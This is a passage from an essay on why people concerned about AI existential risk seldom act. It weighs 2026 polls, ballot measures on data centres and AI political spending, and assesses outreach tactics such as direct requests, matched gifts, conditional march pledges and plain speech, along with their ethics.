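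The tally makes the movement look broader than it was. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The Cato Institute favours light regulation, but anyone can check these facts.

Data centres also affected votes for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their choice and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy were bigger concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

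Very little of this opposition seems to come from fear of extinction. The researchers writing in Talking Points Memo surveyed 1,000 adults in August 2026 and found that 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. They then asked people to explain the opposition in their own words:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as water use | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on daily life | 15% |
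| Broad distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher bills for electricity and water | 10% |

Even the 13 per cent who distrusted AI in general may have been thinking of jobs or fraud. In May 2026, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* had described a backlash over jobs, electricity prices, the environment and the enrichment of the wealthy. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition". Someone who votes against a data centre to protect the local water supply has acted, but not to reduce existential risk.

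The Annenberg surveys show that opposition to data centres can grow quickly without people becoming more pessimistic about AI. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in who responded can't explain the rise. Some may have learned of a proposed site nearby, or heard their neighbours objecting and felt freer to object themselves, as Granovetter's threshold model would predict.

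A local ballot also removes most of what stops people from acting on AI risk. Everyone gets the same direct question, answering it takes a few minutes, and the measure has a good chance of passing. Voting also lets people protect their own water and electricity bills. The vote is therefore a poor test of the two explanations, because people who had been waiting for others and people who had thought nothing could work would both vote.

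Public First, an American political fund that shares its name with Politico's pollster, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Its backers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Leading the Future, a rival fund backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others in the industry, spent at least $54 million.

Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future supported, though many of the latter were in safe seats and would have won anyway. In the race that attracted the most attention, Public First spent $15 million on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he lost a primary in which Leading the Future spent $8 million. These sums are far larger than the $500,000 that the Singularity Institute spent in a year around 2011, but a few very rich donors can account for most of such a total,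 so it is weak evidence of whether millions of worried voters gave anything.

OpenAI's employees had a clearer effect. After the Bores race, the company's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from staff. Unlike most people who worry about AI, the staff were close to the decision and knew whom to complain to.

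Visible action was therefore growing by the end of 2026, though from a small base and mostly over local or economic harms. It could still broaden. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Casar called the election results an "early tremor" of a much bigger political upheaval over AI. He wants the new Democratic majority in the House to protect people's lives as well as their jobs. But a spokesman for Leading the Future noted that any AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so people who backed winning candidates may wait a long time for a law.

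### A talk at Harvard

If people fail to act because they aren't worried enough, then frightening them more should help. Kestin and Soares (2026) measured only the worry, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then spent about 35 minutes drawing out his arguments and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

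About 180 people attended, and 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Average estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
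| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The jump in the median makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median could move only from one midpoint to another, so a few people near the middle could shift it by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. Newcomers moved most, and those who had heard only a little about the subject moved by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

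The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5 per cent. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, which had no comparison group. People who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, although their answers were anonymous.

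Kestin and Soares asked respondents about the risk, their confidence, their occupation and how much they already knew, but not whether they had given money or written to a legislator, or planned to. They collected no names, so they can't follow up. A room where 93 per cent of people already called the risk a global priority would have been a good place to look for sympathetic non-supporters. Counting how many gave $10 or signed a letter on the way out would have revealed much more about the gap between concern and action.

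### Whether people think anyone can stop it

Only questions about control, inevitability or personal influence could distinguish between the two explanations. One survey, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covered inevitability. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the report. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which would greatly exceed the best people at almost every mental task.

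Sixty-seven per cent expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and 23 per cent expected something to prevent it. Meanwhile, 64 per cent thought that it should never be developed, or not until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. At least 31 per cent must therefore have both expected superhuman AI to arrive and opposed developing it under current conditions.

Those who knew most about what AI can already do were the most worried and the least likely to expect that anything would prevent it:

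| Score on questions about current AI | Extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | Expect someone to develop it | Expect something to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 79% | 77% | 15% |
| Moderate | 65% | 66% | 24% |
| Low | 48% | 54% | 31% |

Under Witte's model, the high scorers are the most likely to feel threatened and helpless. But a person can expect superhuman AI and still believe that safety rules would make it less dangerous. Just under two-thirds of all respondents supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety, so many who expected superhuman AI must still have wanted to delay it. Their answers also don't show whether they thought their own help would make a difference.

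When the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, for its poll, he brought up *The Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI was heading. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, adding that it was going to evolve. He expressed two of the four forms of futility, that his own share is too small and that nobody can stop the race. But his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, so he may not believe AI poses an existential risk.

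Another interviewee, Kelly Opp of Albuquerque, also thought AI would keep progressing on its own once it had started, but the speed didn't bother her. People can evidently see AI as unstoppable without being alarmed, so a poll question about inevitability is a weak measure of despair unless the pollster also asks about worry.

Many respondents want somebody else to act. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations or government regulators to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI.

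A truck driver can't set safety standards, so he is right to want a regulator to do it. He would be a bystander only if he thought that pressing the government would help but left that to others. Many people also doubt that the government will respond. About 4 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, was frustrated that he opposed regulation and said of politicians in Washington, "You're all just sitting there." She might be waiting for them to act, have given up on them, or have already written to her senator. A pollster could find out by asking people like her whether a letter from them would make any difference, whether enough other people were already writing, and whether they had written one.

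## Matching outreach to the reason

Unlike a pollster, who has to ask everyone the same questions, a campaigner can follow up on what each person says. This is worth the extra effort because a reply that suits one reason for inaction may not help with another. For example, telling a worried teacher that success depends on her won't help if she thinks the plan is bound to fail, and praising the plan could even do harm if she is waiting for somebody else to carry it out.

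### Finding out what is stopping someone

An open question, such as "What puts you off?", should come first because so many people's reasons fit neither explanation. Neither more hope nor a personal request will do much to persuade someone who has no money to spare or can't stand the people involved. If the answer is vague, three narrower questions may help distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

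| Question | Answer | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you thought this had a one in ten chance of working, what would you do? | "I'd give $500." | She doubts the plan | Imaginary money costs nothing, and she may want to please |
| | "Probably nothing." | She is waiting, or her reason fits neither explanation | She may think the plan could work but that her own gift would add nothing |
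| Would it work if a million people did it? | "Yes." | She doubts her own share, or is waiting | She may be certain that a million people never will |
| | "No." | She doubts the plan | She may not know what the plan is |
| Who do you think should act? | "The government." | She is waiting | Only a government can do some of these jobs, and she may already have written to her senator |
| | "All of us." | She accepts the duty | People rarely disown a duty to someone's face, and may not notice how a crowd affects them |

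The one-in-ten question can also mislead someone who assumes the figure is the campaigner's own estimate. A campaigner who thinks the real chance is closer to one in a thousand has to say so.

A small offer is a better test than any of these questions. The campaigner can show audited accounts to someone who doubts an organisation's bookkeeping, or give an address to someone who doesn't know whom to write to, and see whether that person then acts. A new objection doesn't necessarily mean the first was an excuse, because some people find it hard to say no.

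Campaigners can't match a leaflet to each reader's reason. They can send different messages to randomly chosen groups and count the donations, which shows which message works best on average but not which reason each reader had.

### A plan that a sceptic can check

Someone who sees no chance of success needs a plan specific enough to argue with. Suppose a campaign wants a law that makes companies submit new AI systems for outside testing. The plan works only if a legislator takes notice of constituents' letters, the legislator's bill passes, companies obey the law, and the tests catch a dangerous system in time. If each of these four steps has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the plan has about a 6 per cent chance of working.

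A sceptic might give the first step only a 5 per cent chance because she assumes nobody reads the letters. That would cut the plan's chance of success to 0.6 per cent. If the campaigner can show her that letters get as much attention as he thinks, her estimate should rise tenfold. Or she might show him that the tests would miss the most dangerous systems, and then his estimate should fall. It helps to put a rough number on every step because detail alone can make a plan sound more likely to succeed than it is, as Yudkowsky warned in his 2006 list.

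Past results can also correct an estimate of the chance of success, such as the belief that politicians will never listen. ControlAI is a non-profit that briefs legislators on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. According to its *2025 Impact report*, it briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and persuaded more than 110 UK lawmakers to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. It also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Andrea (2026) writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices.

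These are the organisation's own figures, but journalists have noticed the campaign too. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reported in July that London politicians increasingly think it should. He names Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as leading the effort through ControlAI.

It's harder to say how much of this support ControlAI caused. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares its recruitment of lawmakers, staffing and advantages at launch with those of eight other UK campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. It concludes that further funding for this work is likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction seriously. However, AI was constantly in the news while ControlAI was recruiting, and nobody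 knows how many of the lawmakers would have spoken up without a briefing. Their support also answers only the worry that politicians won't listen, so it gives people who think no law can make AI safe no reason to change their minds.

### Precedents, and effects that people can see

Campaigners often point to dangers that governments have already brought under control. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is now recovering. This disproves the claim that rival countries can never restrain a profitable industry, but AI differs in several ways that make it a harder case:

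- Chemical companies could sell substitutes, while nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence that would be worth as much.
- Scientists had measured the hole over Antarctica, while experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is.
- A country that cheated on the ozone treaty would have done limited damage, while supporters of an AI treaty fear that a single violator could kill everyone.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses different precedents, noting that humanity has backed away from building super-large nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous biological weapons. These are closer to AI because they involve military rivals. But very large warheads had little military use, so countries lost little by giving them up. The biological weapons case is more worrying than the website suggests, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban and then secretly ran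 an enormous weapons programme. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that a treaty is possible and that somebody would break it.

Actions whose effects people can trace may reduce the feeling of futility that Västfjäll and colleagues studied. A donor who can't see the risk of extinction fall by one in a billion can still see that her gift and nine others paid a researcher's salary for a month, or that her member of parliament agreed to a briefing after she wrote. But campaigners might then choose actions for their visibility rather than their effect. A thousand signatures are easy to count but may achieve less than one good, unpublicized meeting.

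Outreach has to be truthful, so if the odds are poor, a campaigner may not claim better ones because hopeful people give more. But a high risk of disaster can coexist with a worthwhile chance of preventing it, and a campaigner can say so. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* describes an October 2026 interview in which Nate Soares put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50 per cent. He also said, "I don't think it's inevitable."

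A campaigner who privately thinks the plan will almost certainly fail has fewer options. He can explain why a small chance of saving billions of lives may still be worth $1,000, and accept the listener's decision if they prefer something more likely to succeed. Pretending to be more hopeful might not work anyway, because Sinclair and colleagues found that people who came to see an action as more effective often didn't become more willing to take it.

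### Asking people directly

The obvious remedy for people who are waiting for others to act is to ask one of them individually. The psychologist Patrick Markey (2000) studied requests for help in 400 online chat groups. Help came more slowly in larger groups, but when the request named one person, it came faster and group size made almost no difference. However, the help was trivial, and the named person knew that everyone could see the request. A mass email that begins with the reader's first name asks for more, and the reader knows that nobody else can see they were asked.

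Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, tested spoken requests for money. Over four days in December 2009, two women rang bells for the Salvation Army outside a supermarket near Boston. Sometimes they only rang their bells and avoided eye contact. At other times they tried to catch each shopper's eye, gave a short greeting and said "Please give today." They collected at one of the two main entrances at some times and at both at others.

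| | Givers per 23 minutes | Donations per 92 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One door, silent | 7.4 | $29.97 |
| One door, spoken request | 11.5 | $50.60 |
| Both doors, silent | 12.4 | $62.83 |
| Both doors, spoken request | 19.0 | $90.87 |

When collectors asked aloud, the number of givers rose by 55 per cent with collectors at one door and by 53 per cent with collectors at two. Donations rose by 69 and 45 per cent respectively. The request contained no information about the charity, so it can't have worked by convincing shoppers that their money would do more good. This suggests that some people who walk past a silent collector do so for reasons other than a belief that giving is futile. Andreoni and colleagues think the request stirs up empathy, which people then relieve by giving. It may also have made each shopper feel that it was up to her to give, but the experiment can't separate the two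 explanations.

Many shoppers didn't want to hear the request. When the women were speaking at only one door, nearly a third of the people who would have used it went in or out another way. That share is uncertain because the researchers had overlooked a third door around the corner and had to estimate its use. Most of the people who avoided the women probably wouldn't have given anyway. Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues (2015), in *Fair Weather Avoidance*, repeated the test at a large superstore and found that only 4.5 per cent of shoppers avoided the collector, and that this avoidance disappeared in very cold weather.

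People can avoid an AI campaigner by not opening an email or not going to a meeting, which is far easier than a shopper avoiding a door. Asking for spare change for a famous charity is also a much smaller request than asking for a career change or a letter to a legislator. The experiment gives good reason to ask people directly, but not to expect 55 per cent more of them to do something difficult.

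### Matching their gifts

A matched donation seems likely to help people who think their own gift is too small, because another donor adds to whatever they give. In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) sent letters to 50,083 previous donors to a liberal American civil liberties group. A third received an ordinary appeal. The others also read that a fellow member would add $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar they gave.

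| Added per dollar | Share who gave | Raised per letter, without the match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| $1 | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| $2 | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| $3 | 2.3% | $0.94 |

Offering a match increased the money raised per letter by 19 per cent on average, but the larger matches raised no more than the smallest. This seems to count against the idea that people hold back because their gift does too little. Each dollar given brings the charity $4 with a $3 match, compared with $2 with a $1 match, so a donor who cared about the size of her effect should have found the larger match much more attractive. The match may have worked mainly as a sign that someone else thought the charity deserved the money, or that now was a good time to give.

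The match raised 55 per cent more per letter in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, but made little difference elsewhere. Karlan and List suggest that donors' political surroundings affected their response, which might mean that a match encourages people who feel outnumbered. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) describes a later experiment with letters to nearly 20,000 previous donors. It found only weak evidence that matching helped, and that some ways of presenting the match could do harm.

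Everyone in both experiments had given to the charity before, yet the match in the first experiment produced only about four extra gifts for every 1,000 letters. We can't tell from either experiment whether the effect would be larger or smaller for someone who has worried about AI for years without giving.

### Telling people what others think

Worried people who keep quiet can mislead one another about how worried they are. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest remark they made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

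One honest sentence at the dinner corrected the misunderstanding, so the remedy can be easy. But one dinner can't show how common such misunderstandings are, and Soares's friends have also suggested to him that officials may simply say what they know their supporters want to hear.

No experiment seems to have tested whether people do more about AI after learning how many others are worried. One of the eleven interventions in the 63-country climate experiment corrected people's guesses about others' concern, but none of the eleven increased tree planting. A campaigner who tries this with AI should quote polls exactly, because a listener who discovers an exaggeration will have good reason to distrust the rest of the message.

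### A march that needs 100,000 people

A conditional pledge helps when an action is worthless unless many people take part. Suppose an employee is considering signing a letter to her company that will succeed only if 50 people sign. Success is worth $1,000 to her, but signing would cause trouble with her boss that she considers as bad as losing $100. She thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that too few people will sign even if she does, a 4 per cent chance that enough will sign without her, and a 1 per cent chance that her signature will decide the outcome.

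If she signs an ordinary letter, she pays $100 for certain and gains $10 on average (1 per cent of $1,000), so she expects to lose $90. If the organiser keeps all the names secret until there are 50, she pays only in the 5 per cent of cases where the letter goes ahead. Her average cost falls to $5, which is less than her average gain, so signing becomes worthwhile. The pledge protects her from acting with too few others, but she may still be tempted to free ride, since in the 4 per cent of cases where the letter would reach 50 names without her, she would be better off not signing.

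The best-known pledge of this kind in AI safety is for a march in Washington to call for an international treaty banning artificial superintelligence. According to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people promise to come, and will otherwise try other strategies. Those who pledge should get at least a month's notice, except in an emergency. There is no deadline, and the organisers say reaching that number could take months or years.

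In *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, Raemon, who designed the pledge page, gives a count of 711 pledges. He particularly wanted to pass 1,000 because he thought people would then start to believe the march might happen. At the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, or about 1 per cent of the target, and 1,896 had signed up for notifications.

MIRI tells visitors to its website that the march depends on 100,000 others, "so you can be sure your presence will count." This is true in the sense that nobody will travel to Washington and find a tiny crowd. But one person staying home wouldn't make the march noticeably smaller, so the pledge doesn't help someone who thinks her own share is too small to matter.

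One reader of Raemon's post said he couldn't promise to attend a protest on an unknown date, because even with 30 days' notice he would be free on fewer than half of all days. Others supported a treaty but didn't share the page's belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Raemon agreed that a protest that large would need to include more points of view, and suggested that people with doubts sign up for notifications.

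They also disagreed about how large the march should be. One reader thought a march of 10,000 would get into the news and make the next one bigger. He said this had happened in Moscow, where a protest of 50,000 to 100,000 people in 2011 led to one about twice the size. Raemon answered that Moscow's first protest was already much larger than 10,000. He expected that once organisers had to recruit beyond people already in AI safety, getting 10,000 marchers would take about as much work as getting 100,000. He also thought people would more readily agree to a single large protest than to a series. Another reader preferred 100,000 because he would fly to Washington to join a march of that size but probably not one of 10,000, which fits Granovetter's threshold model.

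London offers some evidence for starting small. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that the February 2026 march there was far larger than a PauseAI protest the previous summer, which drew only a few dozen people. Neither used a pledge. Hundreds also joined a later march, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, but that figure is too vague to show whether the crowds were still growing. Small marches have so far turned out more people than the pledge, which had produced no march by the end of May. If the pledge ever succeeds, though, it will produce a crowd hundreds of times larger.

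Marchers' demands can also be conditional. The Stop the AI Race campaign asks the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier model development if every other major company credibly does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) writes that he joined its San Francisco march in July because of this demand, and that he would have stayed away from a march with the general message that AI is bad. This is only one marcher's account, but it suggests that people who find the usual slogans hopeless may be drawn to a demand they can imagine someone accepting.

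### When one remedy undoes another

Saying "many capable people are working on this" encourages people who see no chance of success, because capable people don't usually spend years on a hopeless problem, but it gives people who are waiting for others to act an excuse to keep waiting. Saying "almost nobody is working on this" gives the second group a reason to act, but it may confirm the first group's belief that the effort is too small to succeed.

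People who do nothing can't do any less, so the reassuring message lowers support mostly among people who were about to help or who already give. A fundraiser who tested it only on non-supporters would miss this. The discouraging message will lead some listeners to conclude that so few people care because there is nothing to worry about. One of the LessWrong readers described earlier worried about this.

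What an appeal emphasises should depend on the action it asks for. People most need to hear what remains undone if each extra contribution helps regardless of what others do, but they need to know that others are joining if the action requires a crowd. An organisation that wants both marchers and researchers may therefore have to stress the size of the movement to potential marchers and the shortage of people to potential researchers.

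A specific message that suits both listeners is better than telling one that the field is full of talent and the next that it is empty, which would be dishonest even if each statement is true in some sense. An example, with invented figures, is "Twelve good researchers are working on this. They have money for nine salaries next year, and each of the other three costs $150,000." From this, the hopeless listener learns that a competent team exists, and the one who is waiting learns that three salaries will go unfunded if everyone waits.

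Proposing a small, easy first step can also undermine the argument for it. Soares cites SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter thought the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought politicians had never understood that it was about extinction. He asks why anyone who expected everybody to die would propose an annual report.

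He admits that each of them could fit the evidence to what they already believed, so the bill's failure doesn't settle the matter. But the mismatch between a grave warning and a small request also affects appeals to individuals. "This could kill your children, so please enter your email address" sounds odd, and a listener may decide the speaker doesn't mean the warning. Campaigners can reduce the mismatch by admitting that the step is small and explaining what it leads to.

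### Speaking plainly without causing despair

Soares argues more broadly that people who worry about AI, especially those who work in policy, should say what they believe "loudly and often". He thinks listeners will pick up on a speaker's embarrassment about the belief and share it, and are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He adds that speakers needn't act as though the concern is fringe, because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share it.

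Soares's main evidence is the praise that he and Yudkowsky received for their book before it came out. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. Soares reports that famous people they had no connection with rarely replied, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Five out of seven is impressive for such an alarming book, but he and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask. Praising a book is also much easier than backing a treaty. Several members of Congress had praised it privately, but none had yet been willing to do so in public.

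Some commenters agreed with Soares only in part. One supported speaking without shame but pointed out that people who don't believe everyone will die can say just as firmly that the risk is real and that society should do more about it. Another thought speakers shouldn't treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious, because she may feel taken for an idiot and be less willing to explain why she disagrees. Soares accepted that speakers should consider what their listeners believe. He was objecting to people who think disaster is likely but talk about "unlikely but extreme cases".

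Plain speech might also frighten people who don't know what to do next. Witte's model predicts that they will avoid the subject, although the meta-analysis of fear appeals described earlier found no sign that frightening messages backfire when they offer no reassurance. In rare cases, the result could be violence. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk from AI and used PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observes that most people can't do anything to change the course of AI, and that violence might look like the lesser evil to a radicalised young man who believes superintelligence will kill everyone. One case can't show that powerlessness caused the attack, but it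 is a strong reason to offer frightened people lawful things to do.

Some people who discuss how to communicate the danger recommend keeping the argument and the request apart, even though the previous point seems to favour ending every warning with a request. A listener who fears, as XiXiDu did, that agreeing will oblige her to change her life has a motive to find a flaw in the argument. If nobody asks her for anything, she can consider the argument on its merits.

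The speaker can follow both pieces of advice by mentioning that useful actions exist without yet asking for one. He might say that he thinks the danger is serious, that ordinary people can press for better laws, and that he would be glad to talk about it another time. The listener then has no reason to think she is helpless and no request to refuse. The drawback is that some people who would have said yes on the spot will go home and forget, as people with weak wills do. If the listener already accepts the argument, the speaker has no reason to wait, and the supermarket experiment suggests asking her directly.

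### Whether this is manipulation

Sorting people by what is wrong with their motivation can be insulting. A campaigner who responds to "I don't think this would work" by wondering how to treat the listener's sense of futility is no longer considering that the listener may be right. The table of questions above has no row for that possibility. Yudkowsky's rule about dealing with an opponent's factual mistakes first applies here too, but the campaigner may be the one who is mistaken.

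The questions are fair if the answers can change what the campaigner does. If five well-informed people all doubt the same step of a plan, he should work on that step before trying to persuade them. He should also be able to accept "I've thought about it and I prefer malaria charities" as a final answer. Another reasonable check is whether he would be happy to tell the listener what he was doing. He could easily say "I'm asking you by name because people often ignore general appeals", but not "I told you hardly anyone was helping because you seemed like the type to leave it to others".

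Matched donations need particular care because the offer is false if the matching donor would have given the full amount anyway. In that case, the reader's dollar brings in nothing extra. Karlan and List worked with donors who had genuinely made their money conditional on other people's gifts.

The remedies also differ in how much they depend on the cause being good. Showing a sceptic the steps of a plan works best if the plan is sound, because she can look for faults. A friendly greeting and "Please give today" would probably raise as much for a worthless charity as for an excellent one. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that the cost to shoppers of refusing or avoiding such a request was almost as large as the sum collected. A personal request is easiest to defend when the listener already believes in the danger and the plan and has been meaning to help, because it then gets her to do what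 she wanted to do. The same request may get $20 from someone who is still unconvinced without giving her any reason to think the money will help.
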